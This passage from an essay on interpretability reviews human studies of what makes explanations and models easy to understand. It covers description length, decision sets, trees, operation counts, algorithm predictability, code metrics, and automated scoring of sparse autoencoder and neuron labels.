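Fitting the description language to people's errors makes the predictions more accurate, but it weakens the claim that description length is a universal measure of difficulty. If people struggle to learn something that has a short description, we can conclude either that length doesn't predict difficulty or that these people lack one of the language's operations. The theory can't be tested if we are always free to choose the second explanation.

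Three of the octagon sequences have a length of 7, but in the first experiment with preschoolers, the error rates on them were 50%, 73% and 81%, compared with 80% on irregular sequences. Amalric and colleagues could match the children's errors only by assuming that they used the jump to the opposite corner 18% of the time and repetitions within repetitions 14% of the time. For the Munduruku participants, the best-fitting figures were 26% and 54%. These accounts are plausible, but they give each group a different language, so the same sequence no longer has a single length across groups.

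The study of sounds is less open to this objection, because Planton and colleagues took their language from the earlier work on octagons. That language predicted performance better than six other measures, including an approximation to Kolmogorov complexity based on the output of small general-purpose computers. But they revised it after seeing the results. The shortest description of ABBAAB is AB, BA, AB, which splits the BB and the AA. Participants seemed to find such sequences harder than predicted, so the revised language doesn't allow a description to split a run of identical sounds. The revised language fitted the combined data best, but those data included the experiment that had suggested the change.

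A person's language may also change with experience. In *A logical framework to study concept-learning biases*, Abriola, Tano and colleagues (2021) gave 100 people sets of examples that fitted two different rules. In one trial, the 12 examples and 12 non-examples fitted both "feature 1 or feature 2" and "feature 3 and feature 4". The researchers then used new objects that fitted only one of the rules to find out which one each person had learned. People were more likely to build their next rule from features that had been useful in several earlier trials.

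Feldman concluded that the difficulty of a concept reflects its intrinsic mathematical complexity rather than a peculiarity of people. Sigman concluded nearly the opposite, that mathematics fits human thought because human brains produced it. Later evidence favours Sigman insofar as *and*, *or* and *not* are only one choice of basic operations. The invariance theorem limits how much a change of language can alter description length to a constant, but this doesn't support Feldman's conclusion because the concepts he studied are far shorter than that constant.

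These experiments also differ from explaining a model because most participants had to discover a rule from examples, whereas an explanation gives the reader the rule. Parity is the hardest of the six types to discover, but anyone told the rule for the valve can apply it by counting the sensors that are on.

### Preferring a longer explanation

People may also prefer one explanation while finding another easier to learn. In *Simplicity and Probability in Causal Explanation* (2007), the psychologist Tania Lombrozo asked participants to explain a sick alien's two symptoms, either by one disease that could cause both or by two diseases that could cause one each. People preferred the single disease, and chose the pair only when they had disproportionately strong evidence that it was more probable.

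Lombrozo measured simplicity by the number of causes, but a later study with Michael Pacer, *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* (2017), found that people mainly count the causes that an explanation leaves unexplained. Adding a step to a causal chain makes an explanation longer without making it seem less simple. Counting unexplained causes is closer to surprise accounting, which counts coincidences, than to description length.

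Outside such controlled cases, people often favour the longer explanation. In *Evaluating Everyday Explanations*, Zemla, Sloman and colleagues (2017) collected answers from "Explain Like I'm Five", a forum where people ask for simple explanations, and from other websites. Simplicity didn't predict which answers people thought were good. People preferred complex ones with more causes, perhaps because they wanted enough causes to make the outcome seem inevitable.

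In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-Based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2020) collected about 3,000 judgements of which machine-learned rules seemed more plausible. They found no strong preference for short rules, and a weak preference for long ones in some subject areas. One possible reason is the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed statement to be more probable than a less detailed one that it implies.

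The results are compatible if people care about how much an explanation leaves unexplained as well as how long it is. Both of Lombrozo's diagnoses accounted for the same symptoms, so the longer one had no advantage. An everyday explanation with more causes may leave less unexplained, and it would also give a shorter two-part code if the extra causes saved more bits than they took to state. In the conjunction fallacy, however, the added detail makes a statement more convincing without making it more likely to be true. We therefore can't use people's preferences alone to decide whether a measure of simplicity is right.

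### Seven items or four

The best-known limit on how many items people can hold in mind comes from George Miller's 1956 paper on "the magical number seven, plus or minus two". Later researchers put the limit nearer to four. Planton and colleagues note that the two figures can be reconciled if people combine items into chunks, which they hold in mind as single items. For example, someone who seems to remember seven digits may be remembering four chunks.

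Fabien Mathy and Feldman proposed a formula for this, in which a regular run of L items counts as log₂(1 + L). Four unrelated digits count as 4, while 1, 2, 3, 4 counts as only 2.3. So a limit on the number of chunks doesn't set a fixed limit on the number of symbols, which depends on the patterns a person can recognise. The five-year-olds in the octagon experiments could remember an irregular sequence of two positions but not four, yet many could follow a regular path through all eight.

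Machine-learning researchers adopted Miller's number as an informal limit on the size of a model, as in the chess program that allowed about seven clauses in each definition. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who argues for models that people can read directly, cites the same range as a reason to keep models small.

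The number is a poor guide to how long a written explanation can be, because it came from tests of immediate memory, and a reader can look back at a page of rules. It is also unclear what counts as an item, since a single clause may contain several conditions that the reader has to track separately. The Island Game suggests that even seven clauses may be too many when people have to remember and apply them.

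## Interpretability metrics tested on people

Researchers have tested what makes an explanation easy to use by giving people models or explanations that differ in some countable way, such as length, and asking questions about them. Some researchers time the answers or count how many are right. Others ask people how hard the explanation was to use, or check whether people notice when the model is wrong. These measures can give different results, since someone can answer slowly but correctly, or trust a model that is wrong.

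### Lines, terms and new concepts

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested decision sets, which are lists of lines that each give a condition and its result. For example, if an alien is grumpy on a rainy day, or calm on any day, it wants dairy or vegetables. The researchers wrote the explanations by hand. Half were about aliens' meals and half about their medicines, so nobody could answer from what they already knew.

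They recruited 900 online workers and analysed 367, as nearly all the others had failed practice questions. Participants answered three kinds of question. In simulation questions, they chose what the system would recommend. In verification questions, they checked whether a given recommendation fitted the explanation. In counterfactual questions, they worked out whether changing one fact about the alien would change whether the recommendation fitted the explanation.

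The explanations had between two and ten lines, and each result had two or five terms. In separate experiments, Lage and colleagues varied how often each condition appeared and how many "cognitive chunks" an explanation contained. A cognitive chunk is a recurring combination of conditions, such as "coughing or checking the news". An explicit chunk has a name and a line that defines it, while an implicit chunk is written out in full each time it occurs. The table shows how each change affected the time people took to answer correctly.

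| Change to the explanation | Extra seconds, meals | Extra seconds, medicines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One more line | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more term in each result | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more cognitive chunk | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Naming the chunks instead of writing them out | 7.9 | 13 |
| One more appearance of each condition | 0.9 (not significant) | 1.9 (not significant) |

Going from one chunk to five added about 20 seconds, while going from two lines to ten added about 10 seconds. The effect of chunks was significant for both meals and medicines. Lage and colleagues write that the effect of length was significant only for meals, but their table of p-values shows it as significant only for medicines.

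None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, and they think this made any effect show up in response time instead. Leaving out everyone who had failed the practice questions also made a drop in accuracy harder to detect. Participants' ratings of difficulty mostly rose and fell with response time. That may mean people can tell which explanations are easy to use, but online workers also earn more per hour from quick tasks, which may have affected their ratings.

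The type of question mattered about as much as the number of chunks. Counterfactual questions took 9 to 21 seconds longer than simulation questions, and people usually got more of them wrong. A single figure for how hard an explanation is to use therefore leaves out the effect of the question.

Participants had to work through every chunk to reach the answer, but could skip any line that didn't apply. The six seconds may therefore be the time needed for one more step, whether or not it involves a new concept, so the result may not show that new concepts are harder than extra lines.

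More surprisingly, naming chunks slowed people down, even though definitions can shorten an explanation. Defining exclusive-or once, for example, makes the formula for parity far shorter. But each chunk in these explanations appeared only twice, so naming it saved hardly any length, and each question came with a new explanation, so people had no time to get used to the names. An earlier version of the study that used only verification, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018), also found that people seemed to prefer one complex line to several simple ones that each define a concept. However, Lage and colleagues cite an experiment in which intermediate concepts that people recognised sometimes made them faster. Definitions probably help when the reader already knows the concept or will use it many times.

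### Trees, tables and rules

The same rule can appear as a table, a tree or a list, and the layout affects how well people use it. Huysmans and colleagues (2011) compared these formats for credit decisions. People answered faster and more accurately with decision tables, were more confident in their answers, and found the tables easiest to use. However, Lage and colleagues mention a 1992 study in which people preferred trees to tables for games. A measure that depends only on the rule, such as Kolmogorov complexity, can't account for any of these differences.

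Piltaver and colleagues (2016) tested only trees in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, with 98 questions and 69 respondents. They varied the number of leaves, the number of branches at each test and the depth of the tree. The most important factor was how deep into the tree a reader had to go to answer the particular question. This fits Lipton's distinction between the size of a model and the work of using it once, and the explanation suggested above for the effect of chunks, that people are slowed mainly by the steps they have to carry out.

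Shorter explanations aren't always better, because they may leave out information the reader needs. Lage and colleagues cite two studies in which larger models were sometimes easier to interpret, and another in which people needed fairly complete explanations to understand a recommendation system accurately.

### Counting operations

If the number of steps matters, a natural measure is the number of operations a person must carry out to get from input to output. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, tested this measure with 1,000 online participants and analysed data from 930 of them. They counted each comparison, arithmetic step and memory lookup a program performs when it runs the model. The count can differ between inputs to the same model. One decision tree in the paper takes 17 operations for one input and 32 for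 another.

Each participant worked through a decision tree, a logistic regression (which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability) and a neural network with three hidden units. They first calculated each model's yes/no output for one set of inputs, with the arithmetic laid out step by step. One of those inputs was then changed slightly, and they had to give the new output without space to redo the calculation. Someone guessing would get each question right half the time and both right a quarter of the time.

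| Model | Correct on the first input | Correct on the changed input | Correct on both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

People took longer when there were more operations, whatever the type of model. According to the abstract, they also became less accurate, but the results show a clear link with accuracy only for decision trees. For the other two types, the operation count depended only on which of four data sets the researchers used to train the model, so each type had at most four different counts, too few to reveal much of a trend.

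The neural networks also needed more operations than any of the logistic regressions, so we can't tell whether people did worse on them because of the extra work or because networks are harder in some other way. Slack and colleagues suggest that people struggle with models that take more than about 100 operations, but only the largest networks needed more than that. Some participants spent more than half an hour on a network, and the researchers suspect that others never understood the task.

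An operation count also depends on which description of the model people follow. The valve network takes 165 multiplications per decision, but the parity rule with its exceptions takes only a count and a short check. So a high operation count for the network isn't evidence that people can't use a good explanation of it.

### Fewer features, visible workings and trust

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports the most troubling result for simple size measures. Across several experiments, a total of 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. The models made essentially the same predictions, but some used two features of the apartment and others used eight. Some participants could see how the model calculated its prediction, while others saw only the prediction.

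People were better at predicting a model's output when it had few features and they could see its workings, so these models were the most interpretable by the standard of simulatability. But people shown these models didn't follow their advice more closely, and people who could see a model's workings were less likely to notice and correct its large mistakes. The researchers think this was because they had too much information to take in. If so, the details that help someone predict a model's output can distract them from whether that output makes sense. This matters for safety because catching mistakes is one of the main reasons to want an explanation.

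Trust is a different matter again. Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, studied networks that first score named concepts in a picture, such as "red bill", and then use those scores to classify it. They proposed a measure, also called Clarity, that combines three fractions:

Clarity = 3 / (1/S + 1/P + 1/A).

Here S is the fraction of available concepts that the network does not use for a picture, P is the fraction of the used concepts that the picture contains, and A is the fraction of pictures the network classifies correctly. One network for identifying birds uses about 12 of 312 concepts per picture. It gets 53% of those concepts and 70% of the birds right, so its Clarity is 0.69. Another gets 77% of the birds right, but it uses about 50 concepts per picture and only 15% of them are correct, so its Clarity is 0.32.

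Panousis and Marcos showed 50 people the concepts that networks had used for 30 pictures and asked how likely it was that each classification was right. A network's average rating correlated at 0.97 with Clarity and at 0.94 with the fraction of correct concepts alone. The correlation with S, which measures only how few concepts the network used, was 0.63 and not significant. Leaving S out of the formula for Clarity did not change Clarity's correlation with the ratings. People seemed to care about whether the concepts fitted the picture rather than how many there were.

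Judging from the p-values, the study compared only about eight networks, so these correlations are uncertain. An average rating measures how much people trust a network overall, but not whether they trusted it on the pictures it got right. The networks that people trusted more were, if anything, less accurate (a correlation of −0.47, not significant). A measure that tracks trust this closely could still be a poor guide to whether people can catch errors.

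### Complex algorithms that people can predict

In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) challenge the idea that size matters at all. They argue that people can predict an algorithm accurately if and only if it meets three conditions.

- It is *available*, which means that the concept behind it comes readily to mind.
- It is *compact*, which means that its behaviour forms a single unified concept.
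- It is *aligned*, which means that a person who applies the concept gets the same results as the algorithm.

They tested this with 1,250 people in the United States and 25 algorithms for ranking political posts on social media, with about 50 people for each algorithm. Participants studied a ranked feed and tried to work out what determined the order, without being told how the algorithm worked. They practised on ten pairs of posts with feedback, then predicted which post would rank higher in 30 more pairs.

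| The algorithm ranks posts by | How it works | Condition it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of likes | Reads a number | None |
| Severe toxicity | Deep neural network | None |
| Number of first-person pronouns | Counts words | Available |
| Writing quality, or its reverse if the post has many likes | Language model plus a rule | Compact |
| Number of likes with random noise added | Reads a number and changes it | Aligned |

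Predictions were right 85% of the time for the five algorithms that met all three conditions and 54% of the time for the other twenty. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Even the least predictable of the five scored 79.6%, while the most predictable of the twenty scored 61.6%.

In these results, an algorithm's size is a poor guide to whether people can predict it. Counting pronouns takes a line or two of code and measuring toxicity takes a deep neural network, but people predicted the network far better. Popowski and colleagues define compactness by what an algorithm does, regardless of how many features or weights it uses. Likes, views and reposts can count as one concept, "engagement", if people already think of them together. In an appendix, they suggest that the minimum description length of the intended behaviour could measure compactness. The description would be in a language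 whose basic operations are the reader's own concepts. Psychologists have only begun to work out what that language contains, even for simple shapes.

Popowski and colleagues judged for themselves whether each algorithm met each condition, without calculating any description lengths. They admit that there is no clear line between compact and non-compact. Compactness also depends on the reader, since a doctor may see one disease where others see a list of symptoms.

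Part of the theory is almost true by definition, because people who have recognised the concept are bound to predict correctly if applying it gives the same answers as the algorithm. The informative result is that the researchers could identify the predictable algorithms in advance. But they included some deliberately contrived algorithms, so the ones companies actually use may be harder to sort.

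Like Feldman's experiment, this one tested whether people could *discover* a rule. An explanation would supply the concept, so availability would be much less of an obstacle. Anyone told to look for first-person pronouns can count them. We can't tell from this study how much compactness matters once people know the rule.

The 85% is an average for easy comparisons, because each pair had one post from the top eighth of the ranking and one from the bottom eighth.

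Some people predicted an algorithm's choices correctly without understanding it. Among these posts, ranking by likes gave the same answers as ranking by replies, reposts or views. One participant was right 87% of the time by choosing the post with fewer words, although the algorithm used a ratio of likes, reposts and views. Such a shortcut is a behaviourally faithful explanation for these posts but might fail on others. Only 133 of the 1,250 participants described their algorithm closely or exactly, and 125 of those were among the roughly 250 people who saw an algorithm that met all three conditions. (Popowski and colleagues report that 61% of this group did so, but 125 out of 250 is about half.) They accept that anyone who wants to predict an algorithm's errors may need to know how it works inside.

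### What happened to code-complexity metrics

Software engineers have used similar metrics for decades. The best known is cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe introduced in 1976. It counts the independent paths through a program, which for a simple program is the number of yes/no decision points plus one. A program that reads the valve's action from a table of 1,024 entries has no decision points, so it scores 1, the lowest possible value. A program that loops through the sensors to compute the parity scores at least 2, because the loop needs a test for when to stop. By this measure the lookup table is simpler, although a reader would learn much more from the loop.

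*Automatically Assessing Code Understandability* (Scalabrino et al., 2021) compared 121 metrics with 444 evaluations by 63 developers. The metrics covered the code, its documentation and the developers themselves. None captured how well developers understood the code. Combining the metrics worked somewhat better, but not well enough for practical use.

In *Program Comprehension and Code Complexity Metrics*, Peitek and colleagues (2021) scanned the brains of 19 people as they read short pieces of code. They compared the scans and the participants' answers and ratings with 41 code complexity metrics, which explained comprehension only to a limited degree. Longer code demanded more attention, and code with a larger vocabulary put more load on working memory. The vocabulary effect resembles the effect of new concepts in the experiments on alien meals, although the two studies measured very different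 things.

Kohler and colleagues measured policies by the size and speed of their programs. Such measures may separate a program of ten lines from one of ten thousand, but the software studies cast doubt on using them to choose between programs of similar size, where differences in naming, layout and the reader's experience can easily matter more.

### Language models in place of people

Experiments on people are too slow to cover the thousands of dictionary items in a sparse autoencoder. Researchers therefore usually have one language model write a label for each item and a second model score the label by using it to predict when the item will be active. A high score is supposed to mean that the item is interpretable.

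van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested how stable these scores are. They scored about 250 items at a time from autoencoders for two language models, and changed one part of the procedure while keeping the rest fixed. To measure stability, they used the intraclass correlation,

ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within),

where σ²_between is the variance due to lasting differences between items and σ²_within is the variance between repeated scores of the same item. A value of 1 means that every item gets the same score each time, and they count 0.75 or more as good.

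The table gives results for two of their four scores. For the simulation score, a language model uses the label to predict how active the item is at each token. For the detection score, it only has to choose the passages that activate the item. The first number in each cell is for a language model with 160 million weights, and the second is for one with 8 billion.

| What changed | ICC, simulation score | ICC, detection score |
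| --- | --- | --- |
| The collection of texts | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 |
| The random choice of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 |
| The model that writes the label | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 |
| The wording of the label | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 |

Rewording a label made little difference, which is reassuring. Changing the collection of texts made a large difference, but some of that difference may be genuine, since an item that responds to computer code may have a clear meaning in code and none in an encyclopedia. Differences caused by the random choice of examples can't be explained this way. Even the detection score, the most stable of the four, had a reliability of only 0.18 and 0.07.

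Averaging over several random choices would help. With n independent scores, the reliability rises to

n × ICC / (1 + (n − 1) × ICC),

so reaching 0.75 would take about 14 repetitions for the smaller model and 40 for the larger. For the simulation score, no number of repetitions would be enough, because its measured reliability is zero or slightly negative.

Average scores over many items hide how much individual items' scores depend on the choice of examples. For the smaller model, the average detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text. But the ten highest-scoring items on one random choice of examples often overlapped with the top ten on another no more than chance would predict. Together, the choices that van der Ben and colleagues varied also accounted for more of the variation in scores than the design of the autoencoder did. So when two papers report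 different scores for two designs, the difference may come from the scoring procedure.

They studied whether the scores are consistent but didn't compare them with human judgements. Consistency is still necessary, because a score that depends mostly on which examples someone happened to draw can't be a good measure of how well people would understand the item.

A higher score doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder is useful, either. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 autoencoders for three language models. They compared each one's interpretability score with how well it could steer the model, which means pushing the model's output towards a topic by strengthening one of the autoencoder's items. The rank correlation was 0.30, so if we pick two of the autoencoders at random, the one with the higher score is better for steering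 about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When they kept only the items that worked best for steering, the correlation fell to about zero. A language model judged the steering as well, so this result doesn't show what people would find useful.

### Asking crowds to check labels

Researchers usually test such labels on people by showing raters the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and asking whether the label fits. Raters can then approve a label that is too broad. If a neuron responds only to poodles and its label is "dog", the label fits every picture the raters see, but it wrongly implies that the neuron responds to other breeds.

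Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, therefore measured the correlation between a neuron's activity and the presence of the labelled concept across all pictures. If the label were "dog", pictures of dogs that didn't activate the neuron would lower the correlation.

This makes raters' mistakes matter much more. Oikarinen and colleagues estimated that their online workers were wrong about 13% of the time. If a concept appears in 100 pictures out of 10,000, such a rater would correctly mark 87 of them but also mark 1,287 pictures that don't contain it. Only about 6% of the marked pictures would be right. They reduced this problem by combining two people's answers with an estimate of how likely the concept was beforehand. They also showed raters mainly the pictures that would most affect the correlation. These two changes cut the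 estimated cost of the study from $108,000 to $720.

The study compared five methods of labelling neurons, using 100 neurons from each of two vision networks. Oikarinen and colleagues also scored the methods automatically, with the vision model SigLIP in place of the raters, and they report that the resulting ranking agrees with the raters' ranking. The order was identical for one network. For the other, the same method came first in both rankings, but the raters' second-placed method was fourth with SigLIP. Some of the differences in that ranking were within the margin of error.

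For this comparison I used the results in which every picture starts with the same probability of containing the concept. Oikarinen and colleagues prefer a version that starts from SigLIP's estimates. That version is more accurate but less useful for checking SigLIP, because the automatic score influences the human one.

The raters only marked which pictures contained a concept. They didn't predict what a neuron or the whole network would do. The study therefore tests whether a label is accurate when people interpret its words, not whether knowing the label helps anyone. That kind of accuracy is close to what Popowski and colleagues call alignment.

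ALMANACS, a benchmark Mills and colleagues published in 2023, came closer to testing that, though with a language model in place of a human reader. This model was given explanations of another model's answers on twelve safety-related topics, then predicted the other model's answers to new questions. Averaged over the topics, none of the four kinds of explanation led to better predictions than no explanation. The language models used are now far out of date, so the result is mainly of historical interest, though newer tests by Poché and colleagues were hardly more encouraging.

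### The metrics compared

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, still lists evaluation among the field's open problems. The table shows each metric with the human measure researchers have compared it to.

| Metric | Human measure | Agreement | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of lines (Lage and colleagues) | Response time, accuracy, rated difficulty | About 1 second per line; no significant effect on accuracy; rated harder | Readers can skip lines that don't apply |
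| Number of new concepts (Lage and colleagues) | Response time, accuracy, rated difficulty | About 6 seconds per concept; no significant effect on accuracy; rated harder | Each concept also added a step |
| Depth needed to answer a question (Piltaver and colleagues) | Performance on questions about trees | Stronger than for the number of leaves or total depth | Depends on the question as well as the tree |
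| Operation count (Slack and colleagues) | Response time, accuracy | Clear for time; clear for accuracy only with decision trees | Hard to separate from the type of model |
| Few features, visible workings (Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues) | Predicting the model, noticing its errors | Better predictions, but visible workings made errors harder to notice | Improving one result can worsen the other |
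| Few concepts per picture (Panousis and Marcos) | Trust | Correlation of 0.63, not significant | About eight networks; trust may be misplaced |
| Availability, compactness and alignment together (Popowski and colleagues) | Accuracy of predictions | 85% correct, against 54% when any condition fails | Researchers judged the conditions themselves; people had to discover the rule |
| Code-complexity metrics (Scalabrino and colleagues; Peitek and colleagues) | Understanding of code, brain activity | None adequate in the larger study; limited in the other | Most ignore what the reader knows |
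| Language-model scores of labels (van der Ben and colleagues) | None | Not tested | Scores change with the random choice of examples |
| SigLIP scores of labels (Oikarinen and colleagues) | Raters' judgements of which pictures contain a concept | Same best method for both networks; some changes of order for one | Doesn't test whether labels help people |
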